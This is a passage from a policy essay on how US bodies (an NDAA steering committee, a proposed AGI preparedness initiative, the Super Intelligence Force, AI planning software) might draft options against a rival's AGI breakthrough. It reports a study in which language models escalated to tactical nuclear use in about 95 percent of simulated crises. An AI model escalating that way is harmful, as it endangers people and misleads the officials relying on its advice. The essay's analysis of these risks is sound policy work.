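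Most of these people train, equip, pay for or buy forces. The vice chairman is the main link to war planning. The list leaves out the under secretary for policy, whom title 10 makes responsible for helping to write the guidance, and the combatant commanders, whom it makes responsible for drafting the plans. The secretary can add representatives from other parts of the Department of Defense, and he may have done so. But that provision does not cover the CIA or the State Department, which might have to carry out some of the alternatives to an attack.

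The committee's tasks mostly concern how the Pentagon itself should adopt and control advanced AI. It must also assess what adversaries are doing, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop "options and counter-artificial intelligence strategies" to defend against their use of advanced AI. Read literally, that wording covers an adversary that already has the technology and is using it. It would clearly include a plan to protect American networks, but might not include one to sabotage a Chinese project six months before it succeeded. The section does not forbid the committee from studying sabotage, however, so it could interpret its task more broadly.

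It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, had found no public material showing that the committee existed or had met. They add that the Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law did not require it to tell the public or Congress. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee.

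The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. The law requires the committee to meet only once every three months. At that pace, it would hold four meetings by the deadline if it started in April, and fewer if it started late. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the hard disagreements. They do see some promise in the committee, because the Pentagon has used similar ones to speed up work on software and autonomous systems.

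The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report but may add a classified annex. An option for attacking a rival's project would almost certainly go in the annex, so the public part could cover AGI at length without revealing whether such an option existed. The committee expires at the end of 2027. Unless Congress extends it or another office takes over its work, nobody will then have a legal duty under section 1535 to keep its options up to date.

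### Representative Harrigan's amendment

A proposal for the 2027 defence act would connect AGI preparation to war plans much more directly. In June 2026, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Harrigan, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

The initiative would first have to define several levels of AGI for the Pentagon's use. Intelligence agencies could then look for particular abilities, such as advanced cyber operations, strategic deception or research that produces more powerful AI. But the amendment's definition covers systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", and analysts could still disagree about how many domains are enough.

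The Pentagon would then run classified and unclassified exercises on how AGI could cause a crisis, threaten existing operational plans or create an opportunity for the United States. It would write response plans for those scenarios, including how to work with AI developers and the companies that run large computing centres. It would also have to identify any authority, staff or relationships it lacked. Players in RAND's exercises had asked for much the same preparations.

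The amendment would also involve the commands that write war plans. Within a year, the chief digital and AI officer would work with them and the Joint Staff on a plan for bringing the initiative's findings into joint planning, including updates to contingency plans. The deadline applies only to this plan, and the commands might take much longer to rewrite the contingency plans themselves.

Harrigan's proposal would put a technical office in charge of work that usually starts with policy guidance. That office would probably understand AI better than a regional command, and the amendment would require at least half of its technical staff for this work to have graduate training or equivalent experience. The office would also study weaknesses in rivals' AI systems that the United States could exploit. But the chief digital and AI officer does not command the forces that would carry out a plan,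 and the amendment does not specify who would decide if a combatant commander disagreed with the initiative's findings.

None of this was law in mid-November 2026. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee reaches a vote only if the committee allows it. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported that the House approved its version of the act in July by 216 votes to 212. The week before, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills and listed their main AI provisions, which did not include an AGI preparedness programme. Because that comparison came before the vote, it cannot show whether members added Harrigan's text on the floor. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act.

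The provisions Field did list would do less to connect AGI with war plans. The Senate bill would require a strategy for adversarial AI, and the House bill would require a review of policies on autonomous weapons and AI-enabled targeting or planning systems. The Senate bill would also let the government create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, which would be the first command organized around a particular technology. According to Field, neither bill would create a similar command for AGI with its own planners.

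### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name comes from Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, the task force is meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

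Despite its name, the Force commands no troops. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, and Hindustan Times lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as an outside participant.

Michael may be the most useful person for connecting the two groups. He has a leading role in the Force and, as under secretary of defense for research and engineering, a seat on the steering committee. Hegseth is responsible for setting up the committee and belongs to the Force, but he must also attend to everything else the Pentagon does.

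Public accounts of the charter come mainly from Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by other outlets. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes a review of AI-related risks and of how the government learns about hacks, breaches and other incidents. The Force is then to recommend how agencies could respond better with the powers they already have. According to Hindustan Times, its subjects include energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biological threats and the water supply.

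This work could produce good options for responding to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. It is less likely to produce options for dealing with a Chinese laboratory that is about to build AGI but has attacked nobody. Clayton was referring to competition with other countries when he said that "the risk of not being first is high". That is a reason to try to be first, but it doesn't settle what the president should do if the United States seems about to lose.

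The Force has 120 days to report. If the period began on the day of the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's deadline. The president and Congress could therefore receive two reports in the same week, one mostly about risks across the country and the other mostly about the Pentagon. Neither group has a clear instruction to combine them. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar, to head 'super* reports that the Force could continue past 120 days or hand its functions to an agency, which would leave more time to issue such an instruction.

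Other departments are already adapting to the Force. In October the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate cases against foreign states and criminals who misuse AI, and made it the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. A president who asked the Justice Department's task force for options would probably hear about investigations, indictments and lawsuits. These could help against a spy who stole an American model but would do little to stop a laboratory in Beijing within six months.

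### Software that drafts courses of action

A planning staff may also get its first draft from a computer. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a prototype that combines language models with simulations to help staffs write and test plans. Its first intended users included Indo-Pacific Command, the command most likely to write a plan for striking targets in China. Public descriptions of Thunderforge give much more detail about its intended functions than about its performance.

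The Air Force has published results for smaller problems. In a series of 2025 experiments called DASH, it gave software and human teams problems that officers face while directing an air battle, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a target. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software answered in under ten seconds and produced about 30 times as many options as people working without it. But Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the work, said in September 2025 that not all of the software's options were workable.

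The software did better in a later experiment. According to the Air Force, 97 percent of the best system's solutions were workable and tactically sound, compared with 48 percent of the solutions from human teams, which took about 19 minutes. This somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because it compares the best of several programs with ordinary teams. Still, a staff that gets a sound answer in seconds has more time to examine it.

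Officers can check these answers because they know the range of an aircraft and what its weapons can destroy. Nobody has comparable information about how a Chinese AI company would recover from losing a data centre, or how Beijing would respond. A program could write 300 detailed plans for attacking that company, and all of them could contain the same wrong guess about where it keeps copies of its model. The large number of plans might even reassure a president who had asked for more choice.

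Language models can also be poor judges of escalation. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between models, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of them. The models were choosing moves in a game, not drafting plans for officers to correct, and companies have since released newer models. His result is still a reason to test a planning program on crises where waiting might be the right answer, as well as on problems where the user has already decided to attack.

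If several staffs use the same AI model, the president may also lose some of the benefit of asking them separately. If three staffs work independently and each has a 50 percent chance of finding a good option, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one of them will. That chance falls to 50 percent if all three rely on the same model and it produces the option either for all of them or for none. A president could reduce this problem by telling one staff to write its options without the model or with a different one.

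The Pentagon's checks on such tools may arrive late or miss some of them. Section 1533 of the 2026 act created a team to assess the department's AI models, but the assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. Meanwhile, Hegseth told the department in his January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins". Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. A program that 60 planners used to write the country's most dangerous plans could fall below that number.

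### What each author would probably offer

The comparison below is an inference from the current work and powers of each organization that might write the options. No public source shows what any of them has proposed for a rival's breakthrough. Allison's Model II suggests that each would start with its existing routines, but an individual director or commander could depart from them.

| Possible author | Knows best | Authority | Likely first option | Likely weakness |
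|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-Pacific Command | targets and forces around China | drafts war plans, but needs an order to attack | strikes on data centres, with forces ready for a wider war | may treat an AI problem as the start of a war over Taiwan |
| Cyber Command | rivals' networks | can prepare, but probably needs high-level approval for a major attack | disrupt computers or corrupt data | may overrate how long the delay will last |
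| CIA | people, secrets and suppliers | can spy, but needs a presidential finding for sabotage | recruit insiders, steal a model, damage equipment | few outsiders can check the plan |
| White House staff | what the president wants | can ask any department for options, but commands no forces | a mixture of threats, talks and help for American companies | too few people to work out the details |
| AI companies | what the technology can do | control their own projects | more chips, power and government data | a financial interest in the answer |
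| Planning software | whatever its users and training data supply | none | many variations on known plans | may repeat its users' mistakes |

Indo-Pacific Command has the most experience planning on the scale of a war with China. Its planners would have to consider how China might retaliate against American bases, ships and satellites, a question that a small group designing a single act of sabotage could easily neglect. The command's planners might therefore recommend against a strike, as LeMay advised against using force on China's nuclear programme in 1963. If they did plan a strike, it would probably grow, as the small air strike proposed against Cuba did in 1962.

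A rival's project might also extend beyond one command's region. A Chinese company could train a model on computers rented in the Persian Gulf, which is in Central Command's region. If the host country were an American partner, the quickest way to cut off the computers might be for a diplomat to call its government. A regional staff that had spent months studying targets inside China might not think of that option.

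Cyber Command could offer something smaller. By long-standing practice, its commander also heads the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence, so the same person would oversee those watching a laboratory and those who could attack it. But an attack can reveal the hidden access that made it possible. If the laboratory's engineers found and closed that access, the Americans would lose their view of the project just when they most needed to know whether the attack had worked. A good option from Cyber Command would include a second source of information about the project after the attack.

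Congress has at least kept the commander's powers fairly steady. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that section 1508 of the act bars using funds to modify them. The act also requires exercises that compare ways of commanding cyber operations. The Pentagon could use one of these exercises to learn how long officials would take to approve an attack on a foreign laboratory, and which of them would want to stop it.

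The CIA may have the best chance of learning whether the rival is close to AGI, since an engineer inside the project would know more than satellite photographs can show. It would probably also prefer an operation that used the same sources. The agency had a lesser version of this problem in 2001, when its contacts in Afghanistan both informed the president and carried out the plan. If CIA officers estimate the danger, propose the sabotage and judge the results, a president should ask analysts outside the operation to check each estimate.

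Clayton's appointment could make this kind of check easier or harder. As director of national intelligence, he oversees all the intelligence agencies and can compare their conclusions. But he also leads the Force, which is meant to keep America ahead. An analyst who thinks the Chinese project is years behind might feel less free to tell him so, because his task force exists on the assumption that the race is urgent. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, which cites the Washington Post, intelligence agencies have also sought a larger role in evaluating advanced AI models. That would give them more technical knowledge, which they will need whether or not the danger is real.

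White House staff are best placed to combine several departments' work. They could propose that an envoy offer Beijing inspections while Cyber Command prepared an attack and an American laboratory slowed its training. No regional commander could promise the inspections or the slowdown. But Trump cut the National Security Council staff sharply in 2025, and a small staff would depend on the departments for lead times and technical estimates. Its proposal might seem better balanced than a military plan simply because nobody had yet worked out who would do what after the first day.

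The engineers best able to explain a rival's claim would probably work at AI companies, which already share some information with the government. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House announced a formal group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information on security flaws that AI systems find and coordinate their responses. In a crisis, officials would be tempted to call the same companies for advice. An executive might sincerely believe that China was three months from AGI and that the government should respond by giving his company more electricity.

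Each of these authors could do competent work and still leave out the option of an agreement for both countries to pause. Such an agreement would need a diplomat to negotiate it, engineers to design a way of checking it, an American company willing to stop, and intelligence officers able to catch cheating. The steering committee's named members do not include a diplomat or a company executive, and none of the Force's four leaders represents the State Department. The president could assign a small mixed team to draft a pause proposal now, with a deadline and access to the military's plans. If no one is assigned before a crisis, officers with a finished strike plan may be able to brief the president on the first morning, while the people who could write a pause proposal are still finding out who else is working on it.
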